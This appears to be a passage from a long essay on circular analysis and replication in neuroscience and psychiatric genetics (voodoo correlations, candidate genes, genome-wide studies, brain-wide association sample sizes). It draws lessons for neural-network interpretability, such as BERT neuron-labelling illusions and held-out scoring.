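The error can also create a difference between groups. In one study of jealousy, activity in a brain region called the insula had a correlation of 0.88 with men's self-reported jealousy and −0.03 with women's. In a second region, the correlation was 0.88 for women and −0.07 for men. The researchers had picked the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so this selection inflated only one sex's figure in each region. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced the same apparent sex difference.

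Their paper's original title, "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", caused much of the anger that followed. But circular analysis was not limited to social neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, had published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the papers, and another 14% gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that 42% of the papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not rest on the circular part, or the distortion might be small.

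One of their demonstrations shows why nobody can tell from an inflated accuracy alone whether the effect is real. Volunteers had looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks, judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team chose voxels using all the scans, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, which had already influenced the choice of voxels. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, and it did about as well when the team replaced the brain data with random numbers. When the team chose voxels without using the test runs, accuracy for the task fell to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, still significantly better than chance.

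### What the reply rescued

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager defended the field in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They mainly argued that researchers in these studies draw their conclusion in a single step, when a voxel or cluster passes a test covering the whole brain. In their view, the correlation that researchers report afterwards only describes the voxel or cluster that passed.

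This defence is correct about whether an effect exists. If the threshold properly allows for the number of voxels, a region that passes it probably does have some relationship with the trait. Vul and colleagues agreed that many of the relationships were probably real but much weaker than reported. However, the defence depends on the threshold being strict enough. The study of being left out, which Lieberman co-wrote, had used p < 0.005 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels. The critics calculated that pure noise would pass that test in nearly every analysis, or in 60% of them if the brain filled only a tenth of the scanned volume.

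The defence is much weaker for the correlations themselves. Researchers used them to measure the strength of relationships, which they should not have done if the correlations were only descriptions. Vul and colleagues quote a 2005 paper, also co-written by Lieberman, that compared a circular correlation with an ordinary one. It concluded that brain activity accounted for 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, while a questionnaire accounted for 16%.

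Lieberman's group also argued that the inflation was modest, at about 0.12, which is the gap between the average circular correlation and the average independent one in the critics' own survey. This is a poor estimate, partly because the two sets of studies measured different things. The independent correlations were also selected for size, because in samples this small a correlation much below 0.5 often fails to reach significance, and journals prefer significant results. A better test is to reanalyse the same data without the circularity, but in 2009 the critics knew of only one case where this had been done. The correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, so the share of variation it accounted for fell from 66% to 31%. That drop of about 0.25 is roughly twice the group's estimate, though one case can't show what is typical.

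The two sides also disagreed about whether noise alone could produce such high correlations. The critics had simulated studies of 10 people. Lieberman's group objected that the average study had 18, and that noise is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.8 in a study that size. The critics answered that the studies reporting correlations that high had averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16.

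Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, accepted that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. The arithmetic supports a large role for sample size, because with 100 people instead of 16, a correlation of only 0.26 passes p < 0.01, so even a circular analysis can exaggerate less. Yarkoni's argument therefore supports many of the claims that a region is related to a trait, but almost none of the claims about how strong the relation is.

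### Whether the practice stopped

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2009 surveys on later papers, so the evidence is patchy. In 2012, Vul and Pashler had the impression that the biased correlations had become quite rare and that speakers who showed them usually added a disclaimer. They still knew of only one reanalysis of old data, and thought this was because researchers gain little by correcting their own published findings.

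Button (2019), in *Double dipping revisited*, was less satisfied, and thought the error could soon disappear but had not yet. One obstacle is that the average fMRI study in 2015 had only 19 participants, and a researcher who splits so small a group to avoid the error loses much of the power to detect an effect. Many researchers instead choose regions from an anatomical atlas or with a separate task, which avoids circularity if they choose before seeing the results. Registering the plan in advance would prove that they had, but Button found only 102 fMRI registrations on the main public registry since 2013, compared with about 26,000 fMRI articles published in the same period.

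The error remained common in some areas. *From brain to education through machine learning*, a 2024 review of attempts to predict children's reading and mathematics from brain data, found that 15 of the 30 studies that analysed selected brain regions had chosen those regions using the same dataset.

A group that records electrical activity from the scalp audited its own work in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022). The researchers had often chosen electrodes after seeing where the response was strongest, so they reran their analyses with three fixed sets of electrodes. The basic response to regular visual patterns held up well. Subtler effects, such as differences between conditions, depended more on the choice of electrodes. Of 40 such effects, 38 were significant with the original electrodes, but only 29 to 35 were with the fixed sets.

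### Neurons described by their strongest examples

*Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* argued that, in psychology generally, selecting the stimuli can make an analysis circular, just as selecting the measurements can. In interpretability, the circularity usually comes from selecting the stimuli. If a researcher labels a neuron a "song neuron" because the ten sentences that activate it most strongly are all about songs, those sentences cannot also serve as evidence for the label.

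Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, compared the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in different collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were statements about historical events, mostly beginning with a date. In novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these sets could have labelled the neuron with confidence.

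To see how general this was, the team used four text collections totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, against 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

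The geometry of BERT's representations explains this. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where sentences with similar content lie close together. The top examples for a neuron are the points farthest out in one direction. These points are often close to each other, so the sentences resemble one another regardless of what that direction represents. Each text collection also occupies its own part of the space, so the farthest points in the Quora questions have little in common with the farthest points in the novels.

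The finding undermines the labels, but it doesn't show that the neurons are meaningless. In 27% of the word and neuron pairs tested on the novels, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. In 7.4% of pairs, a steady trend appeared in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. Some of what a neuron responds to may therefore carry over from one kind of text to another, even when its top ten sentences don't reveal it.

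Drawing the examples from varied text helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for neurons that promote one specific next word, and noted that each set of strongest examples came from at least two parts of a large, mixed collection of text. It acknowledged that the illusion could still occur, and left the neurons' weaker activity to future work.

Held-out scoring goes further, and is the direct counterpart of the second group of 16 people. It applies the kind of automated grading that Heap and colleagues used on random networks to passages that weren't used to write the description. A pattern that was a coincidence of the first ten sentences will fail. Interpretability researchers have no good reason to skip this step, because another 100,000 sentences cost almost nothing, unlike another brain scan.

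The score still depends on where the new passages come from. "Questions about the meaning of songs" might predict neuron 221 well on unseen Quora questions but fail on Wikipedia, so testing on held-out text from the same source can miss the error. The score also depends on how strongly the passages activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 sentences, and only the 100 that activate it most strongly are about songs. The label "songs" would look perfect on unseen examples from the top 100, yet it would miss 90% of the sentences that activate the neuron. Sampling passages from several sources and at every level of activity addresses both problems.

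A good score on such a sample would show only that the description predicts when the neuron is active. Features from random networks can also score well, so the score would not establish that training produced the pattern. Testing whether the model uses the pattern requires intervening on the neuron.

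## Retesting with very large samples: candidate genes and genome-wide studies

New data can expose a circular result only if the sample is large enough to distinguish a real effect from no effect. Psychiatric geneticists spent more than 20 years testing the same few genes in samples that were far too small to do this. When samples of several hundred thousand people became available, the findings about those genes failed to replicate. Once researchers stopped choosing genes in advance and searched the whole genome, samples of that size also produced findings that have held up.

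### A gene chosen on biological grounds

People's DNA is nearly identical, and geneticists call the places where it differs variants. Twin studies attribute about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression to genetic differences, but they don't identify the variants responsible. Reading DNA was expensive in the 1990s, so researchers used the candidate-gene method. They picked a gene whose known function seemed relevant, read one of its variants in a few hundred people, and checked whether one version was more common among those with the illness.

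The favourite candidate gene for depression was the serotonin transporter gene. Its protein removes the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between neurons, and the most widely prescribed antidepressants block that protein. The gene has a short and a long version, and the short one makes less of the protein. Studies that looked for a direct link between the gene and depression had conflicting results. *Influence of life stress on depression* (Caspi, Sugden and colleagues, 2003) proposed that the short version matters only in people under stress. The idea had some biological support, since mice without a working copy of the gene and monkeys with the short version had reacted badly to stress.

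The team used a study that had followed about 1,000 New Zealanders since early childhood. It tested 847 of them for the variant, counted stressful events such as job losses between the ages of 21 and 26, and assessed depression at 26. Stressful events were associated with a larger rise in symptoms among people who had at least one short copy (p = 0.02). Among those with four or more events, 33% of people with a short copy had been depressed in the past year, compared with 17% of people with two long copies. The team found similar patterns for suicidal thoughts and for childhood maltreatment. It also checked that later events did not "predict" earlier depression, as they might if a stressful life were itself a sign of genetic risk.

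This was careful work for its time, but the groups were small. Only 29 people with two long copies had been through four or more events, so the 17% was five people. A gap that wide between groups of 29 and 91 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The statistical evidence came from the trend across all levels of stress, which for diagnosed depression just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The supporting results came from the same 847 people, so they did not independently confirm the finding.

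Caspi's team warned against drawing clinical conclusions before anyone had replicated the result. But some researchers proposed selling the gene test to the public as a predictor of depression, according to *Much Touted “Depression Risk Gene” May Not Add to Risk After All* (2009), a press release from the US National Institute of Mental Health. By 2018 other papers had cited Caspi's study more than 8,000 times.

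### Six meta-analyses and no agreement

Dozens of teams tried to repeat the finding, with mixed results. Researchers usually try to settle such disputes with a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of earlier reviews, lists three meta-analyses that found the interaction between gene and stress, led by Karg, Sharpley and Bleys. Two earlier ones, led by Munafò and Risch, did not find it, and neither did Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues (2018) in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*.

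| Meta-analysis | Data | Did the gene change the effect of stress? |
|---|---|---|
| Munafò (2009) | 5 studies, 2,999 people | No |
| Risch (2009) | 14 studies, 14,250 people | No |
| Karg (2011) | 54 studies, 40,749 people | Yes, p = 0.00002 |
| Sharpley (2014) | 81 studies, about 55,000 people | Yes, p = 0.0000009 |
| Bleys (2018) | 51 studies, 51,449 people | Yes, odds ratio 1.18 |
| Culverhouse and colleagues (2018) | 31 datasets, 38,802 people | No, odds ratio 1.05 |

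An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. In the last row, the plausible range ran from 0.91 to 1.21.

The disagreement came mainly from the choice of studies. When Karg's team applied its own method to the studies Risch had used, it found no significant interaction either (p = 0.11). The additional studies covered many other kinds of stress, including strokes, hip fractures and a hurricane. A meta-analysis of published papers, however many it includes, reflects any bias in what researchers publish. Duncan and Keller had reviewed 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009, and found that 96% of first reports were significant but only 27% of replication attempts were. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones.

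Caspi (2010) nevertheless considered the question of replication "answered in the affirmative", because several studies with different designs had reported the effect. With that many attempts and that much freedom in how to measure stress and depression, several positive results would be likely even if the effect did not exist.

Culverhouse's team avoided most of these problems. The team agreed on the analysis in advance and published the plan. Each research group then ran the same computer script on its own data, published or not. The team easily detected two well-known risk factors, being female and having been through stress, but not the interaction. Caspi's group objected to excluding studies with fewer than 300 people, and to counting depression at any time of life, since the depression might have come before the stress. The team therefore also ran analyses restricted to data with known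 timing, and again found no interaction. Adding the original New Zealand results to the matching analyses did not make the interaction significant. Some invited groups declined to take part, which is a real weakness. The team also did not rule out a modest effect in limited situations.

Some researchers have continued to look for those situations. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies, reported an interaction with chronic stress but not acute stress. That could be right, but the original hypothesis arose the same way, as an exception that might explain why the gene had no consistent direct link with depression.

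### Eighteen genes and 621,000 people

A team led by Richard Border then tested the whole approach using the 18 genes that had appeared in at least ten studies of depression, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019). The data came from 621,214 people, mostly in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and an international consortium. Each analysis used between 62,138 and 443,264 people. The team registered its plan in advance and examined eight measures of depression and five of hardship or trauma.

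For 16 of the genes, researchers had focused on one variant. Border's team ran about 640 tests on these variants, using a significance threshold of 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003. Chance alone would produce about two significant results at that threshold, and the team found one. Its effect was so small that a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect it reliably. None of the interactions were significant. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66%, but the serotonin variant made no detectable difference to that increase.

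The team also tested the genes using all the common variants in each. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than the rest of the genome. One gene, DRD2, stood out in the consortium data but not in the UK Biobank.

Defenders of candidate genes had argued that huge surveys measure depression too crudely. Border's team simulated an extreme version of this problem by assigning half of all diagnoses and half of all reports of trauma at random. Even then, its sample would have detected almost any effect big enough for a study of 1,000 people to find. A narrower weakness is that the UK Biobank had not measured the serotonin variant directly, so the team inferred it from neighbouring DNA, with an accuracy of at least 92%. The remaining error is too small to hide an effect of the size originally reported.

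The result also shows that a meta-analysis of small studies gives little protection against false positives. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, counted almost 200 candidate genes. It listed 26 that researchers had covered in meta-analyses, which found significant results for seven. Border's team tested the best-known variants of five of those seven, and none had a significant effect.

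### The arithmetic of false findings

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, set out a formula that explains much of this. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of significant findings that are true:

PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those researchers test, 1 − β is the statistical power, and α is the p-value threshold.

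Suppose that for every 1,000 variants with no effect on a disease, one other variant does have an effect, so R = 1/1,000. A study with a power of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.05 will on average detect 0.2 true effects and report 50 false ones. The PPV is 0.2/50.2, or about 0.4%. With a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million, the study will on average detect 0.8 true effects and report 0.00005 false ones, so the PPV is over 99.9%.

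Both changes are needed. Raising the power to 0.8 but keeping the threshold at 0.05 gives a PPV of only 1.6%. Applying the strict threshold to the original small study cuts its power to less than one in 100,000, so it would find almost nothing. The study would need about 32 times as many people to have a power of 0.8 at the strict threshold.

The candidate-gene method depended on how good the researchers' guesses were. If half of them had been right, R would be 1, and the PPV would be 80% even with a power of 0.2. Researchers could argue that they did not choose genes at random, but Border's comparison with the rest of the genome suggests that their guesses were no better than chance.

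The assumed power of 0.2 was also generous. In a 2018 genome-wide study, the variant with the strongest statistical link to depression raised the odds by 4.4% per copy. Border's team calculated that a study would need about 34,000 people to detect it with a power of 0.8 at the usual 0.05 threshold. The median study in Duncan and Keller's review had 345 people, which gives a power of about 0.06, barely above the false alarm rate of 0.05. At that power, a significant result would raise the probability that a hypothesis is true from 50% to only 54%.

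Yet *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?*, a review of 315 papers on genes and environments, found that 67% to 83% of studies had reported significant interactions. Studies with so little power could not find significant interactions that often unless researchers were selecting which analyses to run or which results to publish.

The formula is a simplification. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that Ioannidis's model makes studies look much less informative than they are, but agreed that false claims were more common than many people suspected. The model also divides hypotheses into true and false, whereas a great many variants may each have a tiny effect. The 0.4% figure is therefore not precise, but the record was about as bad as the formula implies. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research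 Findings Are False*, cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times had replicated consistently.

### Testing every variant

In the mid-2000s, chips that read hundreds of thousands of variants from one person's DNA became cheap. In a genome-wide association study, researchers use these chips to test variants across the whole genome, without any theory about which genes matter. For each variant, software checks whether people with more copies of one version tend, for example, to be taller or more often depressed, after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry.

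The threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ comes from the number of tests. There are roughly ten million common variants, but people inherit neighbouring ones together in blocks, so testing one variant largely tests its neighbours. In people of European ancestry, this leaves about a million independent tests, and 0.05 divided by a million is 5×10⁻⁸. If no variant had any effect, a scan using a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false findings, while 95% of scans using 5×10⁻⁸ would produce none. The blocks are shorter in people of African ancestry, so there are more independent tests and the threshold should be stricter.

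No single hospital had enough patients to find small effects at this threshold, so research groups formed consortia. Each group usually runs the same analysis on its own volunteers and sends the results for every variant to a central team, which combines them without needing anyone's raw DNA data. Leading journals came to expect replication in a separate sample before publishing a discovery, and in 2012 *Behavior Genetics* set similar requirements for candidate-gene papers. Both these rules and the chips mattered. Neil Risch, who led the 2009 meta-analysis, said in UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009) that genome-wide studies were more reliable than candidate-gene studies but still needed careful validation.

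Genome-wide studies of depression failed at first. In 2013 a consortium with 9,240 patients found no variant that passed the significance threshold. Its members had reason to persist, because twin studies implied that genes influenced depression and larger scans of other traits were succeeding. By 2018 they had studied 135,458 cases and found 44 associated regions of the genome, and by 2025 they had studied 688,808 cases and found 697 associations. When Border's team retested 16 of the consortium's strongest associations in the UK Biobank, three passed, which was within the range of two to seven that the team had expected for such small effects.

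Height is easier to measure, and the results are much stronger. In 2022 Yengo and colleagues combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height. In new samples of people with European ancestry, these accounted for 40% of the variation in height.

Most genetic influences on depression turned out to raise risk by less than 5%. Ioannidis wrote in 2005 that genetic epidemiology would be "largely utopian" if most true genetic influences on disease were that small, but the field succeeded because it built samples about a thousand times larger than the earlier ones.

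### What the scans leave unexplained

Even hundreds of variants together predict depression poorly. In the 2025 study, a score that added up their effects explained at most 5.8% of the variation in people's underlying risk, which is far too little to predict whether someone will become depressed.

Some associations also reflect people's surroundings. If a variant happens to be more common in a poor region, and poverty causes depression, the variant will seem to cause depression. Adjusting for ancestry removes only part of this bias. Comparing siblings works better, because chance determines which sibling inherits a variant. When Howe and colleagues did this in 2022 with about 178,000 siblings, they found smaller effects for height and depressive symptoms than ordinary scans had.

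Results also transfer badly between populations. The height variants accounted for 40% of the variation in people of European ancestry but only 10% to 20% in people of other ancestries, partly because different populations inherit different blocks of DNA. A chip often detects a variant that has no effect itself but lies near one that does, and in another population the two may not be inherited together.

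Finally, an association does not reveal a mechanism. The common variants with the strongest link to obesity lie inside a gene called FTO, so researchers first looked there for an explanation. In 2015 Claussnitzer and colleagues traced the effect to two distant genes that the variants help control.

These limits are serious, but the associations replicate and support predictions, so human genetics has matured. Specialists abandoned the candidate-gene approach to depression, but some other researchers did not. Border's team found no decline in the number of papers up to 2016. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a recent review, still examines studies of single candidate genes, although it describes a large, dependable interaction between one variant and exercise as statistically unlikely.

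### Hand-picked hypotheses in networks

Choosing what to test works well when effects are large, as Risch said of genes and environments in the NIMH press release. The candidate-gene programme failed because it combined poor guesses with small samples and tiny effects. Cheap genotyping chips then made the guesses unnecessary, and consortia assembled samples large enough to detect tiny effects.

In interpretability, the closest equivalent of a candidate gene is a component or concept that a researcher picks because it seems relevant. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model represents lying internally, train a probe on a few hundred true and false statements, and report that the probe works. An exhaustive search would switch off every neuron in turn, or test every entry in an SAE's dictionary, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. For the 73,728 entries in the Gemma-2-2B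 dictionary, the significance threshold corrected for the number of tests would be about 7×10⁻⁷, which is easy to meet when more text is so easy to get.

The main obstacle is that geneticists had a ready-made list of things to test, and interpretability researchers may not. DNA consists of letters in a fixed order that doesn't depend on any theory of genes. Neurons are also a fixed list, but if superposition is right, the units that matter are combinations of neurons. There are infinitely many combinations, and an SAE's dictionary is only a guess at the right ones. Testing every entry in the dictionary would not test that guess. Cammarata's argument that most neurons are readable is therefore very important, because if it is right, interpretability researchers already have something close to the list that geneticists had.

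Another difficulty is that a search through single components would miss backup routes. Testing all pairs of entries in the Gemma dictionary would take about 2.7 billion tests.

An exhaustive search might also show that a behaviour depends on thousands of components, each with a tiny effect, as height depends on thousands of genetic variants. Researchers could then add up the effects and predict the behaviour fairly well without being able to explain it in a way a person could follow. That would support Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that networks are too complex for short explanations, though the predictions would still be useful to developers. But genetic scores for height are much less accurate in populations unlike the ones they came from, and a score for a model's behaviour could similarly lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

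## Large samples in brain imaging and where that field stands

Brain imaging studies, like candidate-gene studies before them, used small samples to look for weak effects. Scans of thousands of people later undermined most of the small studies that linked differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health. The larger samples cast much less doubt on maps of brain activity during a task, some of which are reliable with only 20 volunteers.

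### How often a study could succeed

In *Power failure* (2013), Button, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the statistical power of neuroscience studies, meaning their chance of detecting the effects they were looking for if those effects were real. They took 49 meta-analyses published in 2011, treated each one's combined result as the true effect, and calculated the power of its median-sized study. The median power was 21%, which is probably an overestimate because published results tend to exaggerate effects.

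The figure is a better guide to neuroscience as a whole than to brain imaging. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) sorted the 730 studies behind it by type. Almost a third were candidate-gene studies, with a median power of 11%, while the 65 imaging studies had a median of 32%. Marcus Munafò, one of Button's co-authors, told National Geographic that the predominance of genetic and drug studies was "a fair criticism". The team had therefore also looked at 461 studies of brain volume in people with mental illnesses. *Serious power failure threatens the entire field of neuroscience* (Jarrett, 2013) gives the median power of those studies as 8%.

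These estimates depend on how large the effects really are, so *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* calculated power for several possible sizes. Across 1,192 articles in cognitive neuroscience, median power was 70% for large effects, 40% for medium ones and 11% for small ones.

### Fifty thousand people

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured effect sizes in studies that compare people's brains with their abilities or symptoms. They used three collections of scans covering about 50,000 people: 11,874 American children aged nine or ten, 1,200 young adults, and 35,735 middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank. For the main analysis they kept 3,928 children who had lain still enough in the scanner. They measured the thickness of the brain's outer layer and the connectivity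 between pairs of regions (how closely activity in the two rises and falls together while a person rests in the scanner). They correlated both with 41 other measures, including test scores and psychiatric symptoms.

The median correlation was 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, and the largest that held up in new data was 0.16. To detect a correlation r with a power of 80% at the ordinary 0.05 threshold, a study needs roughly

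n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / r²

people, where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. For r = 0.06 that is about 2,200. Marek and colleagues calculated that a strict correction for multiple comparisons raises it to 9,500.

The median imaging study had about 25 people. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach 0.40 to be significant at the 0.05 level, which is two and a half times the largest one that replicated. Two groups of 25 could show correlations in opposite directions. Marek and colleagues counted an association as replicated if it was significant and in the same direction in two separate groups of equal size. About 5% of attempts succeeded with fewer than 500 people in each group, rising to 25% with nearly 2,000.

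Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026), in *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, reached a similar estimate by another route, using 63 analyses of data from 52,979 people. In any one study, the measured effects vary across the brain more than the true ones do, because noise adds to the variation:

variance of measured effects = τ² + k²φ²/n

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects across the brain, φ² is the variance due to differences between people, k is the number of groups compared and n is the number of people. The last term shrinks as n grows, so the team could compare studies of different sizes to work out τ², the variance that would remain in an infinitely large study. For psychological traits, only about 1% of brain measures had a true effect above 0.1 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.05. For physical traits such as age and body mass index,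 32% did.

Some of these correlations may reflect how still people lie in the scanner rather than differences in their brains. Noble's team found larger effects when it did not statistically adjust for head movement, even after excluding the people who had moved most. Marek's team also found that its strongest associations weakened after it adjusted for family income and other social factors.

### Getting by with fewer people

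Marek and colleagues thought that thousands of people were necessary even for models that combine signals from across the brain. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) disagreed in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (BWAS stands for brain-wide association studies). Models that combine signals do find stronger relationships than single connections do. In Marek's data, the best model's predictions correlated at 0.39 with children's scores for accumulated knowledge, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection. But the models also fit noise, so the correlation fell on average from 0.46 in the people used to build a model to 0.17 in new people.

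The number of people needed depends on what the model is for. Noble's team calculated that 100 people or fewer are enough to detect some overall association between a psychological trait and the brain. However, two studies can find equally strong associations that come from different patterns, so detecting an association does not give other researchers a pattern they can use.

Sadil and Lindquist (2026), in *From maps to models*, trained models on small groups and tested them on other people. With the full dataset, scans from a language task could predict 24 traits. With only 100 people, the study had at least 80% power for just six of these. In the UK Biobank, predictions for the same person still varied a good deal depending on which 1,000 people the model was trained on. A hospital scoring individual patients needs a stable model, so Marek's warning holds for that purpose.

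Within-person designs avoid much of the problem. They compare the same person's brain during a task and at rest, or before and after a treatment, so stable differences between people cancel out. Marek's team explicitly excluded these designs from its warning, and Noble's team found that fewer than 25 people can be enough to detect the strongest effects of a well-chosen task. But within-person designs can't show how brains vary with a stable trait such as IQ, because that requires comparing different people.

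Scanning each person for longer can reduce the number of people a study needs. In Marek's data, connectivity measures had a reliability of 0.39 in the UK Biobank, which scanned each person at rest for six minutes, and 0.79 in the study of young adults, which did so for an hour. By the formula that relates reliability to observed correlations, this difference would raise a measured correlation by about 42% and halve the number of people needed. The two studies also differed in other ways, such as their volunteers' ages, so scan length may not explain the whole difference in reliability. Scanning half as many people for ten times as long also takes five times as much scanner time, which makes it a poor choice where scanner time, at roughly $1,000 an hour, is the main cost. Longer scans make more sense for rare illnesses, where a study can't recruit thousands of patients however much it spends.

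### Seventy teams and one dataset

A large sample is not much use if the conclusion depends on who analyses it. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people doing a gambling task. All but one had published fMRI research. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses with its usual methods. One question, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Gray matter?*, was whether a region called the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was active when people lost a bet.

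No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. The share was about 6% for three others and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would be 50%.

The teams' unthresholded maps agreed better than their conclusions did. The average correlation between two teams' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis, and from 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest cluster of similar maps. After thresholding, the maps hardly overlapped, except in the voxels that every team called inactive.

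Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of these teams had failed to separate the response to the size of a gain from the general response to the task. The conclusions varied about as much even when the organisers applied the same threshold and the same definition of each region to every team's maps.

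The combined maps clearly supported four of the nine hypotheses, including some that most teams had rejected. This fits the idea that many effects were close to the limit of detection, where a minor choice can decide the result. But all the maps came from the same 108 people, so agreement between the maps cannot show that the findings would hold in other people.

Before the results came out, the organisers had two groups of researchers bet on what share of teams would report a significant result for each hypothesis. Those who had not analysed the data expected an average of 69%, and members of the teams expected 60%. The actual average was under a third.

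### Which task maps survive small samples

Sadil and Lindquist tested the small studies that most laboratories run. They started with 384 people who had done seven tasks in the scanner, drew random groups of 20 to 100, and compared each group's results with those from all 384.

For the movement, language and emotion tasks, samples of 20 people were nearly always enough to detect most of the ten regions that responded most strongly in the full dataset. The social and working-memory tasks needed 40 to 60 people, and the tasks on gambling and reasoning about relations needed 60 to 80. In the language task, regional effects measured in only 20 people had a correlation of over 0.9 with the full results. For gambling, even results from groups of 100 agreed only moderately on which regions were active. The 70 teams had also worked on a gambling task, though a different one, so they may have disagreed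 more than they would have about language or movement.

These results make small studies look somewhat more reliable than they are. The ten strongest regions are the easiest to find, and groups drawn from the same 384 people, all scanned at one university, will agree more than groups from separate laboratories. In the UK Biobank, which used a shorter version of the emotion task, some of the top regions showed up every time only in groups of 100 people or more.

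### What researchers do now

Typical samples have not grown much. Marek's team found that the median study on OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain scans, had 23 participants in September 2021. Button had cited an average of 19 for 2015, although the two figures cover different sets of studies. Many of these studies will have used within-person designs, for which 23 people can be enough.

Brain imaging researchers now normally correct for multiple comparisons, but most don't use permutation tests. Botvinik-Nezer's group compared the methods of 64 teams and found that 48 used the older, theoretical kind of correction, while 14 used methods such as permutation. Preregistration was still rare when Button counted in 2019.

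Data sharing has improved more. *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* describes a growing supply of scans and maps from many laboratories that other researchers can pool. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical analyses on data from 1,080 people and released all the results to help trace why analyses disagree.

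Replication still attracts little support. In Live Science's *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated*, Sarah Genon, a neuroscientist at the Jülich research centre in Germany, says that funders are not excited by studies meant to confirm old work. Luca Kämmer, who is helping to collect a large dataset for retesting published findings, says that researchers praise replication in general but are often more sceptical when he suggests replicating their own studies.

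### Where each use of brain scans stands

Mapping the areas for movement, the senses and language has matured. Surgeons use these maps to avoid damaging those areas. According to Sadil and Lindquist, a well-designed scan of a single patient is reliable enough for this. Repeated scans of one person place the centre of an active area to within about two to four millimetres. When patients are scanned at different hospitals, the location of peak activity varies by an estimated six to eight millimetres, which could matter in an operation.

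Group-level task maps are mostly sound when the task has a strong effect, but doubtful when the effect is subtle. Noble's team counts the discovery of large-scale brain networks among the field's replicable successes. If a study of 40 people reports a surprising new region, the finding is tentative until another study replicates it.

The study of individual differences has not matured. Small studies that link a trait to one brain region or connection have failed badly, though some researchers still run them. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* describes a recent disappointing result but does not conclude that personality is unrelated to the brain. Prediction from large samples works better, but a correlation of 0.39 leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained.

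Psychiatric biomarkers, brain measures that could guide diagnosis or treatment, are in the worst position. In 2017 a team at Weill Cornell Medical College reported four "biotypes" of depression based on brain activity. A follow-up study found that the differences between the biotypes could have arisen by chance. The original analysis had searched about 30,000 brain features for links to 17 clinical ones, and Richard Dinga, who worked on the follow-up, told Live Science that 30,000 coin flips would have given as strong a correlation. Conor Liston, one of the original researchers, accepted that the model had fitted noise but maintained that his team's later studies support the biotypes.

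Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2025), in *Gray matter correlates of childhood maltreatment lack replicability*, looked for the effects of childhood maltreatment on the brain in three groups totalling 3,225 adults. In 18 analyses with a lenient threshold, no voxel was significant in all three groups. The link between maltreatment and depression appeared every time, so the groups were large enough to reveal a strong relationship.

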